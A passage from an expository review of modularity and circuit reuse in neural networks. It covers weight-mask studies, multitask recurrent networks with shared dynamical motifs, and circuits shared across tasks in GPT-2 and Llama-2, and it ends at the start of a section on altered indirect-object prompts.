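Csordás and colleagues compared this with a task in which two different functions share the same input and output units. The network receives two numbers and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them, again modulo 100.

| Network | Tested on | Only addition's weights | Addition's weights deleted | Only multiplication's weights | Multiplication's weights deleted |
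|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | addition | 100 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| Feed-forward | multiplication | 0 | 69 | 100 | 17 |
| LSTM | addition | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LSTM | multiplication | 3 | 6 | 100 | 2 |

Deleting the weights for addition also damages multiplication, moderately in the feed-forward network and almost completely in the LSTM. The masks overlap most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, so there is some specialization. With only its addition weights, the feed-forward network tends to add even when the signal specifies multiplication, which suggests a fairly self-contained adder. The LSTM mostly produces numbers that are neither the sum nor the product.

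Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which caps the Jaccard overlap at 0.26, so Csordás and colleagues also report intersection over minimum (IoMin).

Two different operations thus interfere with each other more than two copies of the same operation do. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. They attribute this to the routing that reuse requires. To add c and d with the adder for a and b, the network must first convert them to the form that this adder accepts, then send the result to a different place. In an ordinary network the same weights must both move and transform the data, and learning a second adder may be easier than learning to move data without changing it.

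They tested this on a series of tasks in which a network classifies handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could undo each scrambling, so all the later layers could be reused. The researchers made reuse as easy as possible by giving every task a fresh first layer and freezing the weights that earlier tasks used. The networks still shared less than 20% of their weights between tasks while unused weights remained, and shared more only when these ran out. Starting new masks with a strong preference for old weights did produce sharing in the later layers, so the old weights were usable.

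These results all come from networks with more capacity than they needed. The feed-forward network for addition and multiplication had five layers of 2,000 units, although a network with layers of 400, 400 and 200 can solve the task. Csordás and colleagues note that networks too small for their task share more weights, and they chose large ones so that sharing forced by limited capacity would not be mistaken for reuse. That choice was sensible for their question, but the extra capacity may partly explain the lack of reuse.

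### Weights for particular combinations

If a network learns a rule, the weights that apply it to familiar cases should also handle new ones. Csordás and colleagues tested this on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions ("JUMP JUMP"). Networks are known to do badly when the test combines familiar words in new ways. In one split, "jump" appears only on its own in training but in combinations at test time.

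A network might fail on the held-out combinations just because it has been trained on too few examples of "jump". To rule this out, the researchers first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of combinations, so the weights could solve everything. They then trained masks on only the restricted training examples. These examples contain every rule the network needs, so a rule-based solution should survive the masking. But the masked networks did far worse on the held-out combinations than networks whose masks were trained on the full data. In the "jump" split, mask training removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the action "JUMP".

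They saw the same pattern on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems. For each of five kinds of problem (adding and subtracting, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting terms), they trained transformers on easy, medium and hard questions. In all five, a mask trained on the easy questions lost accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules govern both. The size of the loss is difficult to interpret because the hard sets contain some easy questions.

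Csordás and colleagues take these results to mean that the networks rely on weights specific to particular combinations, whereas a general solution would reuse the same weights across combinations. The penalty may also be partly responsible, because it favors the smallest subnetwork that handles the training examples. A weight that helps a little with every use of "jump" may be unnecessary for the simplest one. The masked network would then fail on combinations even if the full network processes them all the same way.

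### Subnetworks for parts of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They point out that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a subnetwork that performs one step of a larger task, such as the "twice" in "jump twice". Lepori and colleagues built tasks with two known steps and looked for a subnetwork that performs each step.

In one task, a network sees four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network must pick the image that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or it could learn only what the combination looks like. After training the network, Lepori and colleagues froze it and trained a mask over its weights to detect "inside" while ignoring "touching". They then tested the masked network on examples where the odd image fails only on "inside"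 and on examples where it fails only on "touching". If the checks are separate, the masked network should do better on the "inside" examples, and the network without the weights selected by the mask should do better on the "touching" examples.

Their masks come from continuous sparsification, a method that uses no random draws. It multiplies each weight by a value between 0 and 1, and a setting that rises during training pushes every value towards 0 or 1. They studied two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on three pairs of visual rules, and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on two pairs of grammatical rules. One grammatical task was subject-verb agreement, where the steps are to work out whether the subject is singular or plural and to do the same for the verb. They trained three networks for each task and three masks for each step. They also tried a vision transformer,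 but it never learned the tasks.

In all 16 combinations of network, task and step, the masked network did significantly better on its own step. Deleting the mask's weights had a significantly uneven effect in only 8 (3 of the 4 language cases and 5 of the 12 visual ones). So the evidence for separable steps is fairly good in the language model and patchy in the image networks.

In one visual task, ResNet50 had to check the number of shapes and whether they touch. Deleting subnetworks clearly separated "touching" but not "number", and Lepori and colleagues suggest the network computes "touching" in a small module and "number" more diffusely. But by their own counts, the "touching" masks in two of the three networks kept between 31% and 42% of the eligible weights, while the "number" masks kept 1% to 2%. Perhaps a small set of weights was enough to check the number, but the network had other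 ways to do it, so deleting that set did little harm.

When BERT-Small was pretrained on general text, deletion separated the steps more reliably, and some masks became tiny. In one pretrained model, about 8,600 of 12.8 million weights were enough to distinguish singular from plural subjects in the version of the task with singular sentences. The smallest such mask in a model trained from scratch had about 324,000 weights. Pretraining may have helped because ordinary text already gives a model many uses for this distinction. For ResNet50, pretraining on images from the tasks themselves made no clear difference.

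These results do not contradict the findings on double addition. Lepori and colleagues show that a network can keep two different steps separate, which is specialization. They did not test whether the weights that check "inside" in one task also check it in another task, or at a second point in the same task.

### Masks on random networks

Earlier researchers found that a mask can make a network with random, untrained weights perform surprisingly well. A large random network contains so many possible subnetworks that some of them happen to compute something useful. Mask training might therefore find a subnetwork that detects "inside" even if the trained network doesn't use it to solve its task.

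Lepori and colleagues repeated their whole procedure on untrained networks. Mask training again produced subnetworks that performed one step and not the other, so finding such subnetworks proves little. Deleting a subnetwork's weights reduced accuracy to chance on every task in the untrained ResNet50, and often damaged the step the subnetwork did not perform in the untrained BERT-Small. The deletion results for trained networks mostly differed significantly from these, but three for ResNet50 did not: "inside" and "touching" in the task that combines them, and "number" in the task that combines it with "touching".

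The control with untrained networks is somewhat lenient. For each trained network, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 settings for mask training and kept the one with the cleanest separation under deletion. They used the same settings on the untrained networks without searching again. A new search might have made those networks look more modular.

Csordás and colleagues used a different check, masking only half of a network's layers. If masking had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, except when they masked the early layers of a large feed-forward network trained on double addition. The drop was small in a smaller version of that network. They suspect that the large one combines several parallel routes to the answer, which partial masking interrupts. They also argue that a mask trained on a subset of the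 original examples is unlikely to create a new function, because the trained network already contains a good one.

Retraining an output layer can have the same problem as learning a mask. To test whether a group of neurons could recognise a particular digit, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, retrained the group's output layer. The retrained layer did very well even when the neurons' own weights were random. The test became informative only when they passed the signal through just five neurons. They also confirmed that masks from trained networks performed substantially better than masks from random ones.

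### Combining circuits

Combining masks is another way to test whether they isolate real parts of a network. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, "reverse" reverses it, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. The other four operations work on two strings. Each input includes the name of the operation to perform.

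Unlike the earlier studies, which masked weights, they masked activations. For each operation, they trained a mask to keep as few neuron outputs as possible while matching the full model's answers. They replaced the other outputs with their averages over examples of that operation. To check the method, they wrote programs for four of the operations and compiled each into the weights of a small transformer, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. Mask training recovered every neuron in those circuits.

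In the trained model, the circuits kept between 13% of the neuron outputs (for "copy") and 39% (for the operation that puts the second string before the first). Every circuit for a one-string operation performed that operation with at least 86% accuracy. The "repeat" circuit also copied strings with 90% accuracy and the "echo" circuit with 83%, while the "copy" circuit could do neither "repeat" nor "echo". One would expect this if the longer operations contain the machinery for copying. The other circuits each contain only 42% to 57% of the "copy" circuit, although Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in them.

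Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30, and pairs among "reverse", "swap" and "shift" reached 0.36 to 0.42. Two random sets the size of the "reverse" and "swap" circuits, each 16% of the outputs, would overlap by about 0.09. Some of the excess may come from kinds of parts that every circuit needs. In the copy circuit, for example, most of what remains in the half of the model that writes the answer is the attention that reads the input. Overlap also did not reliably predict what a circuit could do. The "reverse" and "swap" circuits had the highest overlap of the one-string operations (0.42), yet the "reverse" circuit got only 1% of swaps right.

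Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every output that either one needs. The "repeat" and "reverse" circuits solve "echo" 6% and 0% of the time alone, but 78% when merged. "Swap" and "reverse" solve "shift" 7% and 0% of the time alone, and 33% when merged. The researchers see this as a sign of some modularity. But the "reverse" circuit solves its own task 96% of the time alone, and only 10% when merged with "repeat". This loss is at least as informative as the gains, because a network containing two separate modules should be able to do both tasks.

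In a merged circuit, the averages that replace the missing outputs come from whichever operation is first, so the order of merging matters. Replacing the outputs with zeros instead leads to noticeably different circuits. What a circuit can do therefore depends partly on the values that replace the parts it leaves out.

### When separate wiring leads to separate functions

The masks found by Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network's inputs and outputs affect how it divides its work. Béna and Goodman varied the inputs and outputs directly in the two-group network described earlier, in which each group could ideally recognise its own digit and pass one bit to the other.

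The 2021 version of their work used masks as one of three measures of specialization, in a network with 100 neurons per group. They trained a mask to identify one digit using 5% of the weights, then counted how many of those weights lay in each group. By this measure, specialization stayed low until the structural modularity Q passed about 0.4. The other two measures started to rise only after Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between groups remained in each direction.

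In the 2025 version, when each group receives only its own digit, the number of connections between the groups largely determines how far they specialize. When both groups receive both digits, specialization is much weaker and depends mainly on group size. It emerges when a group is too small to recognise two digits by itself. With more neurons, each group can learn both digits, which duplicates the skill.

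This fits the double-addition result, since networks with spare capacity duplicated their work in both studies. Limited capacity removes the duplicates but does not necessarily produce clean modules. In the networks of Csordás and colleagues, it made different functions share weights, whereas in this study it made two groups divide the work between them.

Specialization also depends on the inputs. When the two digits are often the same, each helps predict the other, and the groups specialize less. They specialize more when each group recognizes letters from a different set, since what one group learns is then less useful for the other's task.

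Specialization also changes across time steps. When only one digit is visible, both groups start to process it. Once the other digit appears, each group specializes in its own digit, but this specialization then fades if there are many connections between the groups. A weight mask that is the same at every time step, like those Csordás and colleagues trained for the LSTM, cannot show such changes.

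## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Neuroscientists have studied recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another, to follow how a network's use of its parts changes during a task. They train one network on many short tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with animals, then examine how it works. In the simplest task, the network receives a direction on a circle and has to respond in the same direction. Other tasks require it to respond in the opposite direction, respond from memory after the stimulus has gone, or choose the stronger of two stimuli.

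In 2019, one laboratory trained single networks to perform 20 of these tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) used a simplified set of 15 to find out what the tasks share inside the network. The network receives a fixation signal (1 for "wait", 0 for "respond"), stimuli through two separate channels called modalities, and one rule input per task, which is 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. The rule inputs don't indicate which tasks are similar, so the network has to learn any sharing.

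Most of these networks have 128 or 256 units. If h is the list of their activities and u the list of inputs, each time step computes

h(next) = 0.8 h + 0.2 σ(W h + W_in u + b)

W contains the weights between units, W_in contains the weights from the inputs, and b is a constant for each unit. The activation function σ is usually softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. Training also adds noise.

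### Sorting units by task variance

To find out which units take part in which tasks, the 2019 researchers ran the trained network without noise on all the stimuli of one task. They computed the variance of each unit's activity across stimuli at each moment, then averaged it over the trial to get the unit's task variance. A unit with activity 0 for half of the stimulus directions and 2 for the other half has a task variance of 1. A unit with activity 2 for every direction has a task variance of 0, because its activity does not depend on the stimulus.

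The researchers scaled each unit's 20 task variances so that the largest was 1, then used k-means to sort the units of an example network into about 15 clusters. When they ablated one cluster at a time (a "lesion" in neuroscience), performance dropped on groups of related tasks. One cluster mattered for tasks that require responding in the opposite direction, and two others for decisions about the first and second modality.

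In two of the tasks, the network used separate groups of units to select the relevant input and a shared group to make the decision. Both tasks present two stimuli through both modalities, and the network must pick the stronger one, ignoring the second modality in the first task and the first modality in the second. Most of the units involved fell into three groups: one for each task, and one that both tasks used about equally. Ablating the first task's group made the network fail at that task and left the others intact. Ablating the shared group damaged all the tasks that required choosing the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli.

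Task variance alone would not have shown this, because a unit can vary strongly in two tasks while doing something different in each. Also, a unit that responds only to the rule has a task variance of 0, no matter how important it is.

### Adding and subtracting rule inputs

If tasks are built from common parts, it may be possible to specify one task by combining the rule inputs of others. In the 2019 study, researchers set the rule inputs for "respond in the opposite direction" and "remember, then respond" to 1, and the input for "respond" to −1. Subtracting "respond" from "remember, then respond" should leave only the memory requirement. With this combination, the networks performed "remember, then respond in the opposite direction" well, but they failed without the subtraction.

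However, the networks had already learned this task under its own rule input. The experiment shows that the rule inputs relate to each other arithmetically, but it does not show that a network can assemble a task it has never practised. The method also failed for tasks that require judging whether two stimuli match.

### Fixed points, attractors and motifs

Driscoll and colleagues looked for what the related tasks share by treating the network as a dynamical system. The network's state at any moment is the list of its units' activities, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. While the inputs stay constant, each state determines the next. A fixed point is a state that leads to itself.

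Suppose a network has a single unit whose activity moves halfway towards 2 at every step. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 1.5, then 1.75. The fixed point is 2, and each step multiplies the distance from it by 0.5. Because nearby activity moves towards it, 2 is a stable fixed point, or attractor. If each step multiplied the distance by 1.5 instead, the activity would move away, and the fixed point would be unstable. If the multiplier were 1, the activity would stay wherever an earlier input had put it, so the unit would work as a memory.

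With many units, the multiplier can differ between directions in the space, and these multipliers are the eigenvalues of the dynamics near the fixed point. An unstable fixed point between two stable ones can serve as a decision boundary, since a state on either side moves away from it towards the attractor on that side. A ring attractor is a circle of fixed points. States off the ring move towards it and states on the ring stay put, so the position on the ring can store a direction.

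Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out a computation under a given input. The inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, such as stimulus, memory or response, so each period has its own fixed points. The researchers found these points numerically, by searching for states that barely change from one step to the next.

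To decide whether two tasks share a motif, they mixed the tasks' rule inputs in proportions from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, and located the fixed points for each mixture. They usually followed the fixed point closest to the network's state at the end of the period. They counted the motif as shared if this point moved smoothly and kept its stability, and as distinct if it jumped or its stability changed. A finding of distinct motifs is less certain, because the point might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two inputs.

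*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) constructs two small networks that follow the same path from a given starting state and have the same eigenvalues, but respond differently to disturbances. One has an extra connection from unit y to unit x, so a disturbance to y reaches x only in that network. Because of this further difficulty, the paper compares the tasks of a 15-task network by how the network responds to disturbances. The difficulty is milder when two tasks use the same fixed point in the same network, because the fixed point's location and the network's weights together determine how small disturbances spread. But shared fixed points often move somewhat from one task to another.

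### One ring for two memory tasks

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on just two tasks, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. In both, the network sees a direction, waits after it disappears, and then responds. It should respond in the same direction in MemoryPro and in the opposite direction in MemoryAnti. For a stimulus at 90 degrees, the correct response is 90 degrees in MemoryPro and 270 degrees in MemoryAnti.

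1. Before the stimulus, the state settles at a fixed point whose location depends slightly on the rule input.
2. The stimulus creates two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The rule input shifts the unstable point, so the state moves to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti.
3. The stimulus disappears and the state settles on a ring attractor, at the place for 90 degrees in MemoryPro and for 270 in MemoryAnti.
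4. The fixation signal drops to 0, and the ring rotates into a position where the output weights can read it. The network responds with the stored direction.

The rotation in the last step keeps the network from responding too early. The outputs are weighted sums of the activities, so changes in activity perpendicular to the output weights don't affect the outputs. For example, if an output depended only on unit 1, a ring in the plane of units 2 and 3 would not affect that output until the ring tilted towards unit 1.

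The ring stores the response rather than the stimulus, so a MemoryAnti trial with a stimulus at 90 degrees ends up in the same region of the ring as a MemoryPro trial with a stimulus at 270 degrees. The network writes to the ring differently in the two tasks but reads from it in the same way.

Later researchers have found similar rings. *KPFlow* (2025) reports that 20 recurrent networks trained on four tasks reused rings of fixed points, aligned across similar tasks. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) found a ring for MemoryPro in a 15-task network. The paper's main tool detects where an input changes the dynamics, but the authors acknowledge that showing reuse would require further analysis of each task.

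### Shared motifs and lesions in the 15-task networks

With 15 tasks, there are too many pairs to inspect by hand, so Driscoll and colleagues computed each unit's variance for each period of each task and grouped periods that used similar units. Periods with similar demands fell into the same groups. The network used one ring attractor for several tasks that require remembering a direction, even when the stimulus came through different modalities. For two tasks that require only the category of a stimulus (which half of the circle it is in), the network used the same pair of point attractors, one for each category.

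Some task periods had little in common with any others, namely periods of ReactAnti, which requires an immediate response in the opposite direction, and of two tasks that compare the directions of successive stimuli. An opposite response after a delay and an immediate response in the same direction also had separate stimulus dynamics, with an abrupt jump between them. So sharing doesn't result simply from putting all the tasks in one network. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a comparable division in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions in activity space, while the fifth, which presents the options one after another, used directions nearly perpendicular to those.

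Lesion experiments by Driscoll and colleagues help explain why damage to a cluster affects related tasks. When they ablated the cluster that was most active during delayed responses, MemoryPro trials proceeded almost normally while the stimulus was present, but the ring no longer rotated properly into the position that the outputs read. Removing another cluster, for stimuli that call for the opposite response, had little effect on the fixed points of MemoryPro. The lesions are six selected examples, and the boundaries between clusters depend on an arbitrary threshold. For two of the lesions, the researchers combined adjacent clusters.

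### Learning a new task from old parts

Driscoll and colleagues then tested whether a network can use existing motifs for a new task. They trained networks on other tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only the rule input for MemoryAnti, which is one number per unit.

Networks already trained on the other 14 tasks learned MemoryAnti quickly. So did networks trained on only two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required memory. Networks trained only on same-direction tasks were slower and more variable, and those with no earlier training were slow or failed to learn it. The slower networks that did learn MemoryAnti developed new dynamics for the stimulus period but still reused the old memory ring. The researchers trained five networks for each condition.

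Holding out other tasks gave similar results, except for tasks that had little in common with the rest. On the two tasks that compare stimulus directions, the network never performed as well as one trained from scratch with all its weights free. ReactAnti was easy to learn either way.

This is good evidence that motifs can be used outside the tasks that produced them. It is weaker evidence that a network would reuse them when other solutions are available, because the frozen weights left few alternatives. The networks trained on all tasks at once are more informative about this, since nothing prevented them from learning several rings.

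### Activation function, regularization and training order

The activation function strongly affects how visible this organisation is in single units. In the 2019 study, researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. Most networks with softplus or the similar ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a version of tanh cut off at zero had only two clusters, the minimum the method allowed.

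Driscoll and colleagues argue that the tanh networks have similar clusters, but that these don't line up with individual units. Motifs that might interfere with each other should occupy perpendicular directions. If activities can't be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when they use separate units. With tanh, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both patterns use both units. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the cut-off version of tanh is never negative but still produced few clusters in 2019.

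Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested the idea by ablation. They trained networks on 11 tasks and chose two with no obvious computation in common: responding opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. They divided the activity space into a part for each task and a remainder, either along single units or after a rotation or a more general linear transformation. Higher scores in the table mean a clearer double dissociation.

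| How the space was divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Along single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the tasks appear separable only after one rotates the space. The rotation is trained to find a part sufficient for each task, which raises the same concern as training masks, but the ablation scores come from data not used in that training. The experiment shows specialization but does not establish whether the tanh network reuses anything across tasks.

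In the 2019 experiment, L1 penalties on the recurrent networks' weights or activities changed the number of clusters much less than the choice of activation function did. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that penalties had a large effect, but mainly in feed-forward networks, trained on five arithmetic rules. They scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single rule. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced less specialization, and the first layer stayed broadly shared across rules in all cases.

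Training order also affects how tasks share units. When the 2019 researchers trained tasks one after another, they penalized changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on. The two tasks that require ignoring one modality then used most of the same units to a similar degree, and the separate groups of units for each task nearly disappeared. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks resembled these networks more than networks trained on all tasks at once. However, sharing more units does not necessarily mean more circuit reuse.

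### Why these networks share and others duplicate

These recurrent networks use one ring for several tasks, whereas networks trained on double addition learned two adders when one would have been enough. Driscoll and colleagues considered whether the recurrent networks shared because they were small. They trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and were surprised to find that these still shared motifs, so lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the sharing.

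The inputs and outputs are a more likely explanation. The two sums had separate input and output units, so reusing an adder required moving numbers in and out of it. The memory tasks all use the same output units, so a ring that feeds those units is useful to every task. Separate inputs alone don't seem to prevent reuse, since tasks that receive stimuli through different modalities still share a ring. The networks of Shi and colleagues, which had separate outputs for each rule, shared more in early layers and specialized near the outputs, as expected if outputs matter most. This comparison is indirect, because the two kinds of network differ in many other ways.

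Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks' modular organisation comes from the structure of the 15 tasks, which are variations on a few operations. They also note that fixed points may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan questions how such motifs would be used outside specific trained tasks.

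## Circuits shared between related tasks in language models

The recurrent networks in the previous section shared parts between tasks designed as variations on a few operations. Language models learn from ordinary text, which has no predefined tasks, so researchers have usually worked out the circuit for one narrow task and then looked for its parts in circuits for other tasks. Much of this work starts from indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

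### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. The model dates from 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which here is the score (logit) the model gives "Mary" as the next token minus the score it gives "John". The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

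At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every token up to that point. The head attends most to tokens whose keys match well, and adds information from them, called their values, to the residual stream at the current token. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing the later head's queries, keys or values.

Ordinary activation patching does not separate these influences. If we replace the output of a head in layer 7, everything that reads from it changes too, and we can't tell whether the head affected the answer directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only the route from one head (the sender) to another (the receiver):

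1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Do the same for a version with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the original prompt again, using the sender's output from the second version. Hold the other attention heads at their original values, but let the receiver respond to the change.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver's new value, and let everything after it respond normally.

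The drop in the logit difference measures how much the route matters. If the receiver is the model's output, this drop can already be measured in the third run.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect it directly and found three name mover heads. At the last token, these attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. On average, 59% of their attention went to "Mary". The researchers then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) had the largest effect. These attend to the second "John" and write a signal that steers the name movers away from John. The signal contains both the name and the position of its first mention, and the position has the larger effect. Finally, they traced the inputs to the inhibition heads' values back to duplicate token heads, which link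 the second "John" to the first, and to induction heads, which do this less directly with the help of heads that copy information from one token to the next.

The circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the remaining one. It has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when averages replaced all other heads.

The list of heads in the circuit is still incomplete. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 against an original logit difference of 3.56. Comparisons between the circuits of two tasks therefore use partial lists, and both may be missing backup heads.

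### The same heads for names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the IOI circuit for Colored Objects, a task with no obvious connection to IOI. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small does this task badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Before running the test, they confirmed that GPT-2 Medium also has the IOI circuit.

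Indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects both require the model to choose one of several items in the prompt and copy it. In Colored Objects, duplicate token and induction heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier. Content gatherer heads then bring information about the question to the last token, which directs the mover heads to the colour they copy. In IOI, detecting the repetition instead steers the mover heads away from the repeated name.

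The researchers tested the role of the content gatherers by blocking these heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, close to the one-third expected from guessing among the three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues counted a head as important if it ranked in the top 2% at any stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads important in at least one task, 25 were important in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.04 for random sets of this size. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were important only in IOI, and three content gatherers only in Colored Objects. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever token it attends to.

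The exact percentage depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to quantify circuit overlap.

### Redirecting four heads

On the Colored Objects task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but attended to all the colour words without favouring the wrong ones. If these heads steer the mover heads in any task, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours should help the mover heads pick the right one.

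Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, and changed nothing else in the model. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they redirected only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they redirected only the negative mover head.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the intervention relied on the researchers' knowledge of which colours were wrong. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if it attends to wrong answers. The change in the mover heads is more informative, because the researchers did not alter them. On average, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% and their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%, while their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across the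 model, the heads that had affected the output most before the intervention also tended to gain most from it (a rank correlation of 0.69).

This is stronger evidence than the overlap because it tests how the heads affect one another. A head could appear in both circuits but have an unrelated function in each. The researchers used a relationship they knew from the names task to predict an effect in the colours task, and they found that effect. The prediction could have failed, for example if the mover heads responded to the inhibition signal only when choosing between names.

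This intervention shows that the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit can work in a second task, Colored Objects, but the model doesn't use them well there without the intervention. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late in the network for these heads to use it.

### Tasks that share little

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues studied the greater-than task, which requires a different kind of computation. The model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for this task shares essentially nothing with the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, it has 18 components, and MLP blocks perform most of the number comparison. It shares three components with the IOI circuit and four with the Colored Objects circuit. These are Jaccard overlaps of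 about 0.07 and 0.10, compared with 0.78 between IOI and Colored Objects.

Only four attention heads are shared, and they perform general functions. Three are induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a pattern, and the fourth is a mover head.

A circuit for naming capital cities partly overlaps with the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects. After "The capital of France is", mover heads attend to "France" and write out the capital. Four of the seven heads in this last step are also used in both other tasks. The earlier steps rely on MLP blocks, so only four of the circuit's 16 components are shared overall. Two tasks can therefore share heads in their final step even if they find the answer in different ways.

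### Continuing a sequence

The tasks in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) are much more alike. GPT-2 Small continued sequences of numerals, number words and months placed inside short sentences, such as "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March." The researchers removed heads and MLP blocks one at a time, replacing the output of each with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences. They kept a component only if removing it would lower performance below 80% of the full model's.

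They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives each circuit's logit difference between the next item and the last one shown, as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| IOI | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The number words circuit handles numerals well because it contains almost all of the numerals circuit. Some values are above 100 because removing components can also remove interference. Sharing is uneven, since the numerals circuit handles months well but the months circuit gets less than half the normal score on numerals. The IOI circuit is a useful control because it included every MLP block, so the good scores in the other rows can't come from the MLP blocks alone.

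Four attention heads were important in all three circuits, and removing any one of them from a circuit cut performance by at least 28%. Lan and colleagues found that one head links neighbouring members of a sequence, but only if they are in order. Another passes this information to the last token, and a third attends to the most recent member and tends to output its successor. Given a numeral from 1 to 97, the third head ranks the next number among its top five outputs 87% of the time, against 3% for the average head. Given "August", it outputs words like "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September". This may be because the shared part works with positions in a sequence and other parts turn the result back into a month. The MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next item.

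The fourth head is a duplicate token head from the IOI circuit. Lan and colleagues think it responds to the repeated wording in the prompts for all three tasks, so part of the overlap probably reflects the prompt format.

They also studied Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. Three of its heads mattered for all three sequences, and two of these resembled the sequence detector and the successor head in GPT-2 Small. They then ablated the full set of heads for one sequence task (80 to 90 heads) and tested the model on arithmetic. It failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions.

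This suggests that counting and arithmetic share heads. But random heads are a weak comparison, because they often aren't important for any particular task. Some of the selected heads may also be needed for every task, and ruling that out would require a test on unrelated tasks.

### An extra mention of the right name

The studies above compared different tasks. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead changed the wording of one task so that the known algorithm should fail. They added "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the gift of the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm, which suppresses repeated names, leaves no answer. In a second variant, Mary occurs three times.

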